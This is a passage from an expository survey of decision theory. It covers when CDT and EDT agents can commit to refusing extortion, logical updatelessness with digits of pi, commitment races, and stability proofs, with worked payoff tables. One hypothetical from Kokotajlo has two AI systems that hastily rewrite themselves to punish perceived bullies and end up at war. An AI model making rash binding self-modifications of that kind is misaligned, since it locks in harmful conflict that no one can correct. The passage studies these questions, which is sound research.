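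The method also fails for some connections that are not continuous. For example, a predictor might leave the box empty if there is any chance that the agent will take both. Cooper and colleagues prove that, if discontinuous functions are allowed, there is a problem in which no reasonable set of beliefs lets a CDT agent settle on the best policy. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent must take seriously that it could be any exact copy of itself that might exist, and must not believe itself to be somewhere that its policy makes impossible. They also assume that the things that depend on the agent randomize independently each time they act, and they show that they can't drop this assumption. Their model gives every being the agent might be the same utility function, so they assume that a simulated agent cares about the real payoff.

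Even where the theorem applies, a CDT agent may have no good reason to hold the beliefs the theorem requires. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear shoes of different colors. If each twin considers only the people who see what she sees, she is certain which twin she is, and CDT tells her to defect. To avoid this, she has to give some probability to being the twin whose shoes are a different color from the ones she sees. A predictor who analyzes the agent's code without running it raises the same difficulty. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that is sure to act as it does, including a prediction in someone else's mind. An agent that accepts this has a causal reason to take one box from almost any good predictor. But an agent may instead think that it could no more be a calculation about itself than a photograph of itself.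 It will then set s to 0 when it knows that the predictor ran no copy, and it will take both boxes when it sees the million.

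## When is it too late to commit to refusing extortion?

In Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, an agent can profit from being disposed to give up money. Under extortion, it does better if it is disposed to refuse, because a blackmailer who expects a refusal may never make the threat. If the threat comes anyway, refusing leaves the agent worse off than paying. Soares and Fallenstein describe three blackmail problems in which the target is a program that has grown rich by trading stocks. The blackmailer is an AI researcher with a reputation for honesty. Once she has a program's source code, she can predict perfectly how it will respond.

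### Counterfactual blackmail

In counterfactual blackmail, the researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the program at least $150 million each. The virus stays inactive for a day after its release, and the program can stop it only by sending her $100 million in that time. She doesn't want to lose her own money, so she releases the virus only if she is quite sure that the program will pay.

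Suppose the program can rewrite itself before she obtains its code. If it remains an ordinary CDT agent, she will predict that it pays, and it will lose $100 million. If it installs a successor that refuses, she won't release the virus, and it will lose nothing. Installing the successor affects the code she reads, so a CDT agent should be willing to spend up to $100 million to do it.

After the researcher has released the virus and sent her demand, the same program pays. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so turning itself into a refuser now would leave it $50 million worse off. Both cutoffs have passed. The program can't undo the release, and refusing would have saved it money only if no virus had come, but it now knows that one has. An EDT agent isn't subject to the causal cutoff, but it pays too, because the informational cutoff alone stops it from committing.

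### Retro blackmail

In retro blackmail, the researcher already has the program's original code. The program then gets a chance to rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus, and she allows for this in her prediction. The program could adopt a patch that would make it refuse blackmail. Nobody has threatened the program yet, so it has not ruled out a future without a virus. The informational cutoff has therefore not passed, but a CDT agent still declines the patch.

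It reasons that the researcher will work out what an instance of the original code would do if someone offered it the patch. The CDT agent regards that instance's choice as independent of its own, which leaves four possible results:

| | The instance would take the patch | The instance would decline it |
|---|---|---|
| The program takes the patch | No virus; loses $0 | Virus; refuses and loses $150 million |
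| The program declines it | No virus; loses $0 | Virus; pays and loses $100 million |

If the instance would take the patch, the program is safe whatever it does. If the instance would decline, the virus is coming, and the patch will only stop the program from paying the lower price. By this reasoning, declining is never worse and may save $50 million.

Soares and Fallenstein also give an opposing argument. The instance has the same code as the program and faces the same choice, so it will reach the same conclusion. If the program takes the patch, so does the instance, and no virus comes. If the program declines, the instance declines too, and the program loses $100 million. So only the top left and bottom right results in the table can occur, and taking the patch leads to the better of the two.

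An EDT agent takes the patch because it treats its own choice as evidence about the instance's choice. An agent that accounts for logical dependence also takes it, even if it updates on everything it learns. The causal cutoff is the only obstacle to taking the patch here, so making a CDT agent updateless doesn't protect it.

The CDT agent calculates that the patch costs $50 million multiplied by the probability that the instance would decline it. In a footnote, Soares and Fallenstein observe that an agent might consistently set that probability to 1, and would then pay $49 million to keep the patch from being installed. It would later pay the researcher $100 million, losing $149 million in total, whereas an agent that chose the patch for itself would have lost nothing. The CDT agent would still think it had saved $1 million, because it believes it would have lost $150 million with the patch.

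As in the copied program's prisoner's dilemma, the CDT agent's reasoning would be sound if an outsider made the change. If an engineer installed the patch by hand, and the researcher could not have foreseen this from the copied code, she would release the virus. The patched program would then lose $150 million instead of $100 million.

Offering the agent a patch earlier doesn't help by itself. Soares and Fallenstein say that a CDT agent would decline the patch even before the researcher had obtained its original code, because she will obtain a snapshot from before the change. The agent would install the patch if she was also going to look at its new code before deciding.

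The agent may not know whether she will look. Let q be its probability that she will base her decision on its new code, and suppose it is sure that she will otherwise release the virus. The patch is worth installing if

q × $100 million > (1 − q) × $50 million

which holds when q is above one third. The corresponding threshold in Newcomb's problem was only about 1 in 1,000. A CDT agent can therefore be quite unsure that the researcher is using its old code and still leave itself open to blackmail. (The threshold is also one third if the agent suspects that it is itself the instance she is running, provided that it cares about the original program's money.)

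### A threat that has not yet reached its target

In retro blackmail, the researcher has not yet decided what to do. Suppose instead that on Sunday she reads the program's current code and releases the virus if she predicts that the program will pay. Her demand will arrive on Monday evening. On Monday morning the program can still rewrite itself, but it doesn't know whether she released the virus.

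In counterfactual mugging, a CDT agent that didn't know how the coin had landed was willing to commit, as long as Omega hadn't yet read its code. Here the agent is uncertain about the result of a prediction it can no longer affect, so its uncertainty gives it no reason to commit. If it assigns probability d to the virus having been released, becoming a refuser raises its expected loss from $100 million × d to $150 million × d. At d = 0.01 the commitment costs only $500,000 on average, but the agent never gains from it, whatever the value of d. The calculation is the same as in retro blackmail, although the researcher acted before the program in one case and will act after it in the other.

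On Monday morning, an EDT agent commits to refusing and expects to be $100 million better off, since becoming a refuser is evidence that the researcher foresaw a refusal. By Monday night, an agent that has not committed has either heard the demand, in which case it pays, or learned that there is none.

### Evidential blackmail

In the third problem, the program owns shares in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumors. The program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would force the executive out and cost the program $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there will be a scandal and predicts whether the program would pay her $100 million if it received a certain message. She sends the message if there will be no scandal and she predicts payment, or if there will be a scandal and she predicts refusal, but not otherwise. In the message she explains all this, without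 revealing which case holds, and asks for the money. The problem involves no virus and, strictly speaking, no threat.

The program can't affect the scandal. Its policy affects only when it hears from her:

| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the message | Message comes; loses $100 million | No message; loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
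| Refuse | No message; loses $0 | Message comes; loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

The first total is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, and the second is 0.004 × $150 million. Before any message comes, an EDT agent makes the same calculation and finds that committing to refuse is worth $99.6 million. This holds even if the researcher has already made her prediction, or made it from an old copy of the code, because an EDT agent still expects her prediction to match its commitment.

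Once the EDT agent has the message, it pays. It now knows that there is no scandal if it pays and that there is one if it refuses, so paying means losing $100 million and refusing means losing $150 million. Only the informational cutoff prevents it from committing to refuse. Refusing was advantageous because in 99.6% of cases there is no scandal and a refuser receives no message, but an agent that has the message has ruled those cases out.

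In transparent Newcomb, seeing the full box ended a correlation between the agent's choice and the money, whereas the researcher's message creates one between the agent's policy and the scandal. Before the message arrives, the scandal is 0.4% likely for payers and refusers alike, so the agent's policy is no evidence about it. The correlation appears only among agents that have received the message, because the researcher selects them by comparing the scandal with her prediction.

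A CDT agent needs no commitment here because, once it has the message, it considers the scandal beyond its influence and sees that paying would only cost it $100 million. However, a blackmailer who holds an old copy of the code can exploit a CDT agent that has time to prepare, while one who sends carefully selected news can exploit an EDT agent that has not prepared.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a household version called XOR blackmail ("exclusive or", because exactly one of two conditions must hold). The rumor is about termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage, and the predictor's letter asks for $1,000. Some defenders of EDT hold that an agent who knows its own inclinations well enough will stop treating its choices as evidence about their hidden causes. This may help with the smoking lesion, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it doesn't with the letter. An EDT agent pays even if it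 knows itself perfectly and is already sure it will pay. The exception is an agent that gives paying a probability of exactly zero and so can't evaluate that option.

An EDT agent can accept that refusing is the better policy and still pay once it receives the message, because it is then choosing an act and knows that it is one of the recipients. Among recipients, payers lose $100 million and refusers lose $150 million, because the researcher writes to payers when all is well and to refusers when it isn't. Among all the programs she considers, payers lose about $100 million more on average than refusers. This second comparison seems better for judging a policy, since a payer keeps receiving these messages because of its policy. Sjölander lists XOR blackmail among the problems on which decision theorists have reached no consensus, and he attributes such disputes partly to people comparing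 theories without defining what it means to perform well.

Committing in time may be difficult in practice. The researcher explains her scheme only in the message, so a program that has never considered such schemes will learn of this one too late to commit. To be safe, it would have to commit in advance to a general rule, such as never paying anyone who has done nothing for it except send a message.

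### Threats that don't depend on the target's policy

Suppose now that the researcher releases the virus without predicting anything or reading anyone's code, and would have released it whatever the code said. A program that pays loses $100 million, and a program that refuses loses $150 million. No agent gains by committing to refuse, not even an updateless agent or one that counts logical dependence, because the release does not depend on the agent's policy in any way. Neither cutoff is the reason, since committing before it would have gained nothing either. For the target, the threat is like a flood that will do $150 million of damage unless the target spends $100 million on a barrier.

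Whether a blackmailer gains by threatening people in this way depends on the payoffs. *Factors of extortion scenarios* names the main ones: the harm to the target, the cost to the threatener of carrying out the threat, and the size of the demand compared with the threat. Suppose the researcher cares only about her average return. If releasing the virus would cost her $150 million, the threat is worth making when she expects more than 60% of targets to pay. If it would cost her only $1 million, about 1% is enough. Blackmailers who can carry out their threats cheaply therefore have little need to predict whether a target will pay, and a reputation for refusing gives less protection against them.

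The blackmailer's decision may still depend on what she expects of targets in general. Suppose a thousand programs run the same code, and she studies how that code responds to threats before deciding whether to release the virus. She hasn't made a prediction about any individual program, but if they all refuse for the same reason, she will foresee it and won't release it. An agent that takes logical dependence into account should then refuse. A blackmailer might also commit to ignoring all predictions, hoping to do so before her targets can commit. If she does this because she expects them to give in, her threat still depends on their policies.

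### How much depends on perfect prediction and honesty?

These results assume a blackmailer who never errs and never lies, but in counterfactual blackmail that perfection matters little. Suppose the researcher reads the program's new code and is right with probability a, whether the program is a payer or a refuser. A payer then loses $100 million × a on average, and a refuser loses $150 million × (1 − a). Refusing is the better policy if a is above 0.6. With 90% accuracy, a payer loses $90 million on average and a refuser $15 million, so committing in time is worth $75 million. After the demand arrives, refusing costs $50 million more than paying, however accurate she is.

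The accuracy of the blackmailer's prediction matters more if the demand is small compared with the harm. In Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail problem, the blackmailer can start a program that will publish a damaging secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 each to her and her target, unless the target sends her $1,000. CDT and EDT agents would both pay to bind themselves to refuse if they could do so before she makes her prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay. A refuser then loses $900 on average, slightly less than the $1,000 it would lose by always paying. With an error rate of 0.11%, it would lose $1,100 on average, and paying would be the better policy.

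An agent following functional decision theory compares the average losses from paying and refusing, even after it receives the letter. If the error rate is 0.09%, it refuses because that policy saves $100 on average, although it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will lose it $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. Schwarz, a critic of the theory, says its defenders judge a pattern of behavior by how good it is for the agent. A CDT agent can agree that the pattern was worth adopting earlier and still see no reason to lose an extra $999,000 by following it now.

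The objection is much stronger against evidential blackmail. Suppose the researcher's predictions are 99% accurate. A refuser could receive her message either because there is a scandal and she predicted correctly (0.4% × 99% = 0.396%) or because there is no scandal and she predicted wrongly (99.6% × 1% = 0.996%). The second is more likely, so the probability of a scandal given the message and a refusal is only 28%. An EDT agent then expects to lose about $43 million by refusing and $100 million by paying, so it refuses without any commitment. With Soares and Fallenstein's figures, it pays only if the researcher is more than about 99.8% accurate.

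Her honesty matters just as much, because an EDT agent will refuse if it thinks there is more than about a 1 in 500 chance that she sends the same message to everyone. In counterfactual blackmail, the agent only needs to trust that its payment will stop the virus, and it will pay if it thinks this is more than two-thirds likely.

A blackmailer can make up for weaker predictions by choosing her targets and her price. The required accuracy depends on how likely the bad news was to begin with and on how much she asks for:

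| Probability of the bad news | Demand | Harm | EDT agent pays if accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $100 million | $150 million | 99.8% |
| 50% | $100 million | $150 million | 83% |
| 0.4% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 53% |

If she asks for $1,000 and the termites would do $1,000,000 of damage, she needs to predict only slightly better than chance. Exploiting EDT agents therefore does not generally require near-perfect prediction, although extracting $100 million from an agent that considers a scandal very unlikely does.

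*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes a case with no outside predictor. Captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it landed tails. A light then flashes in each of two rounds. It is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and otherwise it is green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later flash red too. He forgets the first round before the second begins, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

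If John doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, the red light he sees might be the rigged one from the second round, so it is weaker evidence of tails. Under one common way of assigning probabilities after memory loss, the chance of torture falls to about 87%. If John is an EDT agent and cares enough about that difference, he will pay, even though paying only makes the light less informative. Before the first flash, he would have committed to not paying, because the chance of torture is 50% under either policy and refusing saves him about $1 on average. The informational cutoff can therefore cost an EDT agent money even if nobody else is predicting its behavior.

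Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail also supports their objection that EDT makes agents pay for good news, but they consider their own case stronger because John has to predict only himself. They acknowledge that their case relies on a disputed view about evidence. On a rival view, when John sees red, he learns only that he sees red at least once, and paying doesn't lower his probability of torture.

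### Which cutoff applies to which agent

An agent that follows functional decision theory refuses in all three of Soares and Fallenstein's problems without needing to commit. The table shows whether a CDT or EDT agent would commit to refusing at a given moment and, if not, what stops it. The table assumes a perfect predictor.

| Case and moment | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual blackmail, before the researcher reads the code | Commits | Commits |
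| Counterfactual blackmail, after the demand arrives | Both cutoffs; pays | Informational cutoff; pays |
| Retro blackmail, before the researcher decides | Causal cutoff; stays a payer | Commits |
| Prediction made, but no threat heard yet | Causal cutoff; stays a payer | Commits |
| Evidential blackmail, before the message | Needs no commitment | Commits |
| Evidential blackmail, after the message | Refuses without a commitment | Informational cutoff; pays |
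| Threat that doesn't depend on any target's policy | Nothing to gain at any time; pays | Nothing to gain at any time; pays |

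## Does working out a mathematical fact also close off a commitment?

In the cases so far, agents have lost their reason to commit by receiving news, such as Omega's report of the coin or the researcher's message. An agent can also lose that reason by working out a mathematical fact.

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about a statement that an agent could in principle prove or disprove but hasn't yet. For example, anyone who knows what pi is has enough information to work out whether its 10,000th decimal digit is even, but until they do the calculation, a probability of 1/2 seems reasonable. Standard probability theory rules this out because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1 from the start. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes an alternative called *logical induction*. A logical inductor treats sentences of arithmetic like stocks and sets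 their prices, which serve as probabilities, each day while a slow process of deduction proves more theorems.

### A mugging with a digit of pi

The post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discusses a counterfactual mugging in which a digit of pi replaces the coin. Suppose Omega uses the 10,000th digit. If it is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 if the digit had been even. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for the $100.

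The post treats committing as writing a successor. A program must write its successor today, when it can't yet compute the digit, but the successor will have all the computing power it needs. The program only has to decide whether the successor pays when it has proof that the digit is even. This amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. With a 50% chance of each, the bet is worth $4,950, so the program writes a successor that pays. If it had first calculated that the digit is even, the bet would have been worth −$100, and it would have written a successor that refuses.

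The program received no new information from outside in the meantime, so the informational cutoff applies to calculations as well as observations. As with the witness to the coin toss, this cutoff can approach gradually if the program has a quick but fallible way to estimate whether the digit is even. For a CDT program, the causal cutoff also applies if Omega has already made its prediction from the old code.

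### A fact without a date

An agent may not know the result of a coin toss either because the coin hasn't landed yet or because nobody has told the agent. There was no moment at which the digit of pi became 8, so the only "before" that applies to it is before the agent works it out.

Two agents that have observed the same things can thus be on opposite sides of the cutoff because one has thought for longer. To stay ignorant, an agent would have to avoid a line of thought rather than an observation, perhaps without knowing where that line leads. An agent that computes the digit in its first second of existence may never be able to commit, like Meacham's agent whose first beliefs already include the contents of the boxes.

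Updatelessness is also harder to define. If the agent's original probabilities follow the standard rules, they already give probability 1 to the digit being 8, and an agent that keeps to them will refuse to pay. To pay, it must keep giving weight to a possibility it now knows is contradictory. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* asks whether an agent should accept bargains that help its copies in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5, even after it has worked out that 2 + 2 = 4. Answering yes is startling, but it is hard to avoid for anyone who thinks an agent should always do what it would have committed to doing, because an agent willing to bet on digits of pi would have written an agent that pays. Someone who shares DiGiovanni's view of earlier and later selves can reject that premise.

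Some mathematical facts are too simple to raise the problem. A commenter on the post observes that if Omega had used a statement as simple as 1 = 1, no agent would have committed to paying, so it isn't clear that an updateless agent should pay. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* considers the agent's abilities too, and says that a "stupid" agent, one that can't compute the outcome, should agree to pay.

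Another commenter doubts that the problem is well defined. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have had to work out what the agent would do on finding it even, but an agent that checked would have found it odd. Omega could feed a false answer into the agent's code wherever it computes the digit. But the code might compute the digit in several ways, some well hidden, and the prediction would then depend on how the programmer had arranged the calculation. Another proposal in the post's comments is that Omega compare the shortest proof that the agent pays if the digit is even with the shortest proof that it refuses, and believe whichever is shorter.

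A simpler repair is to have Omega estimate how likely the agent is to pay on an even digit before either of them can compute the digit. Later, when both can compute it, Omega pays the $10,000 on an odd digit with that probability. Nobody has to imagine that a false mathematical statement is true, and committing early is still worth $4,950 if Omega can foresee what the successor will do.

### The later self as the "son" of the earlier one

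Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, has proposed making an agent updateless about mathematics by limiting the computation available to the part of it that chooses a policy. Withholding the digit is not enough, because the agent might compute it while choosing. The agent treats any mathematical fact beyond the computation limit as something it will observe later, and its policy specifies what to do for each possible result of the harder calculations. With one second to think, for example, it might choose the policy "compute the 10,000th digit, and pay if it is even".

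A policy like this is a program, since a single program can do the hard calculations and then act on the results. So the limited agent is choosing which program to run once it has more computing power. An agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself makes the same choice when it designs its successor. Garrabrant concludes that being logically updateless is the same as being the "son" of a more limited agent. The Son of EDT, for instance, would be EDT made updateless about whatever its parent had not yet worked out.

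This doesn't remove the causal cutoff. If the limited agent uses CDT, its son will still treat a prediction made from an old snapshot as fixed, however little mathematics the agent knew. Garrabrant leaves open which decision theory the limited agent should use.

He also finds it unsatisfying to describe a theory as "Son of X", because it is hard to know what X will turn itself into, and anyone with good independent reasons to like the result would have given it its own name. One reply is that if we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision about what to become, and if we don't, we already have a problem. But X may make that decision after a single second of thought, when even a good decision theory has little reasoning to base it on.

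### How long should the agent think first?

The agent needs to compute to choose a policy, and every calculation may reveal a mathematical fact. According to Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, an agent that thinks too little before choosing will estimate mathematical facts poorly and may choose a terrible policy, while an agent that thinks too much will learn facts it would have been better off not reacting to and will do worse in bargaining.

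In the digit mugging, for example, a program that thinks too briefly might follow a crude rule that gives an odd digit a probability of only 0.5%. It would then refuse a bet that was worth $4,950 at even odds. If it thinks long enough to compute the digit, it will refuse for a better reason but lose the same opportunity. The agent has plenty of time between those two points here, since it can see that it should bet at even odds long before it has computed 10,000 digits. One proposal is to make the thinking time adjustable and try to prove that the agent does well on sufficiently distant problems if that time is long enough. This would help analyze such agents, but it wouldn't determine how long they should think.

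The choice is harder when the facts concern other agents. In the ultimatum game, suppose the responder is a program that has settled on refusing any offer below $9, and the proposer has a copy of her code. Her response is the output of a known program, so the proposer can compute it as one would a digit of pi.

A CDT proposer treats the responder's policy as a fixed cause once it no longer depends on anything the proposer might install, whether or not the proposer has thought about it. A proposer that counts logical dependence may still have reason to commit after that point. If the responder chose her policy by predicting the proposer, then its becoming a program that never offers more than $5 may be correlated with her having settled for less. But once the proposer has worked out that she will hold out for $9, that correlation is no more useful to it than the predictor's accuracy is to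 an EDT agent looking at a full box, so it offers $9. It has reached the informational cutoff by thinking about her, whereas the CDT proposer was limited by the causal cutoff.

### Commitment races

The proposer would therefore like to commit before it thinks about her, and she would like to commit before she thinks about the proposer. In a *commitment race*, each agent can gain by committing before it learns what the others have committed to, so all of them are under pressure to commit sooner than they otherwise should. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, gives the example of the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. With some illustrative payoffs for one of the drivers:

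| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −10 |
| Go straight | 10 | −100 |

A driver who learns that the other has committed to going straight will swerve and lose 10 rather than crash and lose 100. Suppose each driver expects that if it waits, the other will commit. Waiting is then worth −10. If d is the probability that the other driver will learn of the commitment in time to swerve, committing is worth 10d − 100(1 − d), which is better than −10 if d is above 9/11, or about 82%. If both drivers put d at 90%, each expects to lose only 1 by committing, so they both commit and each loses 100.

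Kokotajlo stresses that being "first" in these races depends on which commitments an agent has learned about when it makes its own choice, not on clock time. An agent that commits on Tuesday without having thought about its rival can be ahead of a rival that committed on Monday after working out what the agent would do. Wei Dai expects the same pressure to affect people who build such agents. Each builder has an incentive to give its system less thinking time than would otherwise be best, so that the system commits sooner and avoids reacting to others' commitments.

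In another of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They adopt slightly different definitions of a fair demand, so when they meet years later, each considers the other a bully and they go to war. Kokotajlo argues that the race would push systems to commit before they were capable enough to foresee this. He says he holds these views weakly and isn't certain the problem is a big one, but he recalls once resolving to be updateless from then on and later being glad that he had no way to bind himself.

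A simple way out would be for an agent to commit before it simulates its rivals. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post, originally relied on this idea, but its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw and now claims only that the proposal could stop slightly incompatible commitments from turning into a disaster. An earlier post, *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, raises the related question of how parties who have different values and will share one AI should decide how much weight to give each party's values. If they agree on the weights now, the weights will probably look wrong once they know more mathematics. They could instead let the AI settle the weights later, or bargain as if they knew even less than they do now.

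### Does updatelessness solve the problem?

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on logically updateless agents, argues that it doesn't. Information usually helps an agent choose better, but reacting to it also gives others a way to influence the agent. In chicken, a driver who goes straight only if the other swerves will never crash, but anyone who knows this can win by committing to go straight. A driver who ignores what the other does can't be exploited this way, but may crash. Soto also argues that an agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, others can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent isn't really using the information.

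In his reply to Soto, Yudkowsky objects to the idea that an updateless agent is afraid of information. In his view, it should never need to stay ignorant, because it can respond to any fact as its earlier self would have wanted. The exception is when another agent punishes it simply for knowing something, and Yudkowsky thinks the punishing agent should end up worse off for doing so. Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn freely and use what it learns. He is concerned about how it chooses its policy, because it has to decide in advance which facts its actions will depend on, with only its prior to go by. Agents with different priors may choose policies that conflict.

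A policy for chicken shows what each of them has right. Suppose a driver commits in advance to going straight with some probability x even after learning that the other has committed to go straight. The other then expects 10(1 − x) − 100x. If x is above 1/11, this is less than the 0 it would get if both swerved. A threat to crash slightly more than one time in 11 therefore makes bullying unprofitable, and the driver doesn't have to avoid learning anything. But the policy works only if the other driver foresees it. If the other has already committed without foreseeing it, the driver loses about 18 on average, compared with 10 for swerving. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how likely each driver thinks it is that the other has foreseen its policy, and their priors may differ.

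Some people would make an agent updateless about observations but have it always use the results of its calculations. It would pay Omega when a coin lands tails but refuse when a digit of pi is even. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it would give up only the gains from cases like the digit mugging, which may be rare. Soto replies that the distinction between observations and calculations may not be sharp and, more importantly, that other agents might not follow it. A rival that has committed without working anything out can easily exploit an agent that always responds to what it works out about its rivals.

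### What do the stability proofs cover?

If some version of updateless decision theory could handle mathematical facts, an agent using it should not want to replace it. Demski and colleagues say that an agent's properties *tile* if the agent has no motive to change them. They study agents that choose their whole policy at once, and also an older version of the theory, in which the agent uses the prior but chooses each response separately.

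That version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press either a red or a green button in each of two rounds, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it knows which round it is in and expects to press red in the other, it will press red. It might then want to turn itself into an agent that chooses whole policies.

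Demski and colleagues prove that the older version has no incentive to modify itself if it expects no such failures. They admit that their simplest proof nearly assumes its conclusion. A better proof requires the agent to know that its later choices will follow the same theory, but not what they will be. However, each modification may change only one response, and the agent must already know how good its later choice will be. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it, which an agent with limited computing power usually can't do.

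None of these proofs covers an agent that is still learning mathematics, because they rely on a fixed prior and a definite list of possible observations. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so a policy chosen using them would be arbitrary. A calculation also changes an agent's beliefs in ways that don't correspond to any single observation. Demski and colleagues suggest treating the agent's entire state of belief as the observation, but a full description of that state is longer than any sentence to which the inductor has yet assigned a probability. They describe a way around this difficulty and conjecture that some further conditions would lead to a theorem. Soto and Demski had earlier defined a version of the theory for logical inductors, but it was not very good and did not lead to a stability theorem.

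A bet on a biased coin illustrates the desired behavior. Omega asks the agent for $10 on heads, and pays it $100 on tails if Omega predicts it would have paid on heads. The agent first watches some practice tosses. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should learn from them and pay only if it puts the chance of heads below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over every set of practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and always pay. An updateless agent with a good prior acts correctly in both cases. The hope is that it could treat calculations the same way, using whatever it works out unless it has a specific reason not to.

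In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski counts the need for a prior as a drawback of the theory and asks which mathematical truths the prior should include. CDT and EDT avoid this question because they use only the agent's present beliefs.

The main objection in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* is that an updateless agent may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Even a complete stability theorem would not answer this objection. Suppose a faulty early calculation gives the 10,000th digit a 99% chance of being odd. By that estimate, it is worth committing to pay Omega up to $990,000 if the digit is even in exchange for $10,000 if it is odd. An agent that is updateless about mathematics will still pay after it has found the fault. Its stability preserves the mistake, because it judges every possible self-modification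 by the same faulty estimate and so won't want to change.

The post argues for an EDT agent that chooses its policies using everything it knows at the time (the Son of EDT). Such an agent can use the mathematics it has done before each modification, and it may have to do a lot before it sees any reason to modify itself. The post doesn't prove its case, and it acknowledges two weaknesses. EDT does not tile, so the agent might go through a series of increasingly obscure modifications. It might also start modifying itself as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing, though the post adds that no decision theory makes it safe to give a new agent that power. If Garrabrant is right, the Son of EDT is updateless about any mathematics its parent had not yet done, so the proposal still needs an answer to Wei Dai's question of how long to think before committing.

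## Could an agent commit according to what it used to believe?

An agent that knows the coin landed tails can still work out what it would have wanted before it found out. Suppose a program keeps a file of the probabilities it held on Sunday, and on Monday it learns that Omega's coin landed tails. On Tuesday it can open the file, find the policy that was best by Sunday's probabilities, and install a successor that follows that policy and so will pay Omega the $100.

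As in the earlier cases, the program can commit but has no motive to. By Tuesday's probabilities, a successor built from the old file can at best tie with the one the program would otherwise install, and here it does $100 worse. A donor could create a motive by offering $150 to any program that goes back to its old probabilities, but then going back would also be the better choice by Tuesday's probabilities.

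A program that went back without any such reward would already be deciding by Sunday's probabilities. It would be updateless about what it learned on Monday, and it would pay Omega whether or not it rewrote itself. The retroactive commitments that some theorists propose would therefore appeal mainly to agents that have little need of them. The underlying dispute is about which probabilities an agent should use to make decisions.

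### How far back should the agent go?

DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) argues that people may treat the fact that they themselves are observing something as evidence about the world, even if their earlier selves would have wanted to forbid some of the resulting bets. In the discussion of the post, Wei Dai objected that agents who reason like this will be rare. In Dai's view, many agents will expect their later selves to act against their present preferences, but won't want to fix a detailed policy yet because their later selves will have more computing power. These agents will have reason to make themselves updateless, and most later agents will descend from them. Dai found it odd that so few agents would use a correct way of reasoning.

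DiGiovanni replied that an agent should become updateless with respect to the prior it has when it modifies itself. It can still use everything it learned before then. Most later agents will have been bound by a predecessor not to update. No predecessor has bound him, so he isn't surprised that a different way of reasoning is best for him.

Dai then imagined someone who isn't yet sure that becoming updateless is a good idea. She can resolve today that, if she ever decides in favor, she will use today's prior and not the one she has on that later day. Dai saw nothing to stop her. But when the day comes, she could also reflect that she would have resolved at fifteen to use the prior she had then, if she had known about the subject. She didn't make that resolution only because of a historical accident, which she can now correct, so she might ask why she shouldn't act as if she had made it.

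DiGiovanni answered that he sees no mistake to correct from his present perspective. Only a hypothetical predecessor, choosing among plans before knowing who he was, would see one. He also doubted that resolving to use today's prior would always achieve its purpose. If the purpose is to keep cooperating with agents who are now in a similar position, the resolution may fail, because their decisions may be much less correlated once they have learned different things.

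Suppose a program will learn the result of Omega's coin toss on Wednesday and rewrite itself on Friday, and Omega will read its code on Saturday. On Monday, a binding resolution to use Monday's prior on Friday is worth $4,950. This is an ordinary commitment because the program makes it before learning the result, even though it rewrites itself later. If the resolution doesn't bind the program and the coin lands tails, the program will judge on Friday that using Monday's prior costs $100. Now suppose there is a second mugging, and the program already knew on Monday that its coin had landed tails. Even on Monday, resolving to use a still earlier prior for that mugging would have looked like a loss of $100. A program that always judges by its present beliefs therefore has a principled reason to stop the regress at its earliest binding resolution. No earlier version of the program had both the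 ability and a reason to bind the later ones.

Dai replies that people are not like this program. Their conscious choices depend on ideas they have come to accept, and they don't have a fixed algorithm and a well-defined utility function from which to calculate the right prior. DiGiovanni agrees about people but doesn't think this counts against his view.

Someone might keep a resolution that doesn't bind her because her earlier self would have wanted her to. But the same reason applies to what she would have wanted at fifteen, and it isn't obvious which earlier selves she could disregard. She might instead keep it because she actually made it, as people keep promises. She could then ignore what she would have wanted at fifteen, since she made no promise at that age, but she would need a principle that resolutions bind like promises, which Dai's argument doesn't provide. Another participant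 in the discussion asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to be able to lock in their choices.

A very early prior may also be incomplete. A fifteen-year-old who has never heard of Omega gives no probability to its offer, so someone would have to extend her prior before using it. (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, describe an agent that does this, revising its prior whenever it conceives of new possibilities.)

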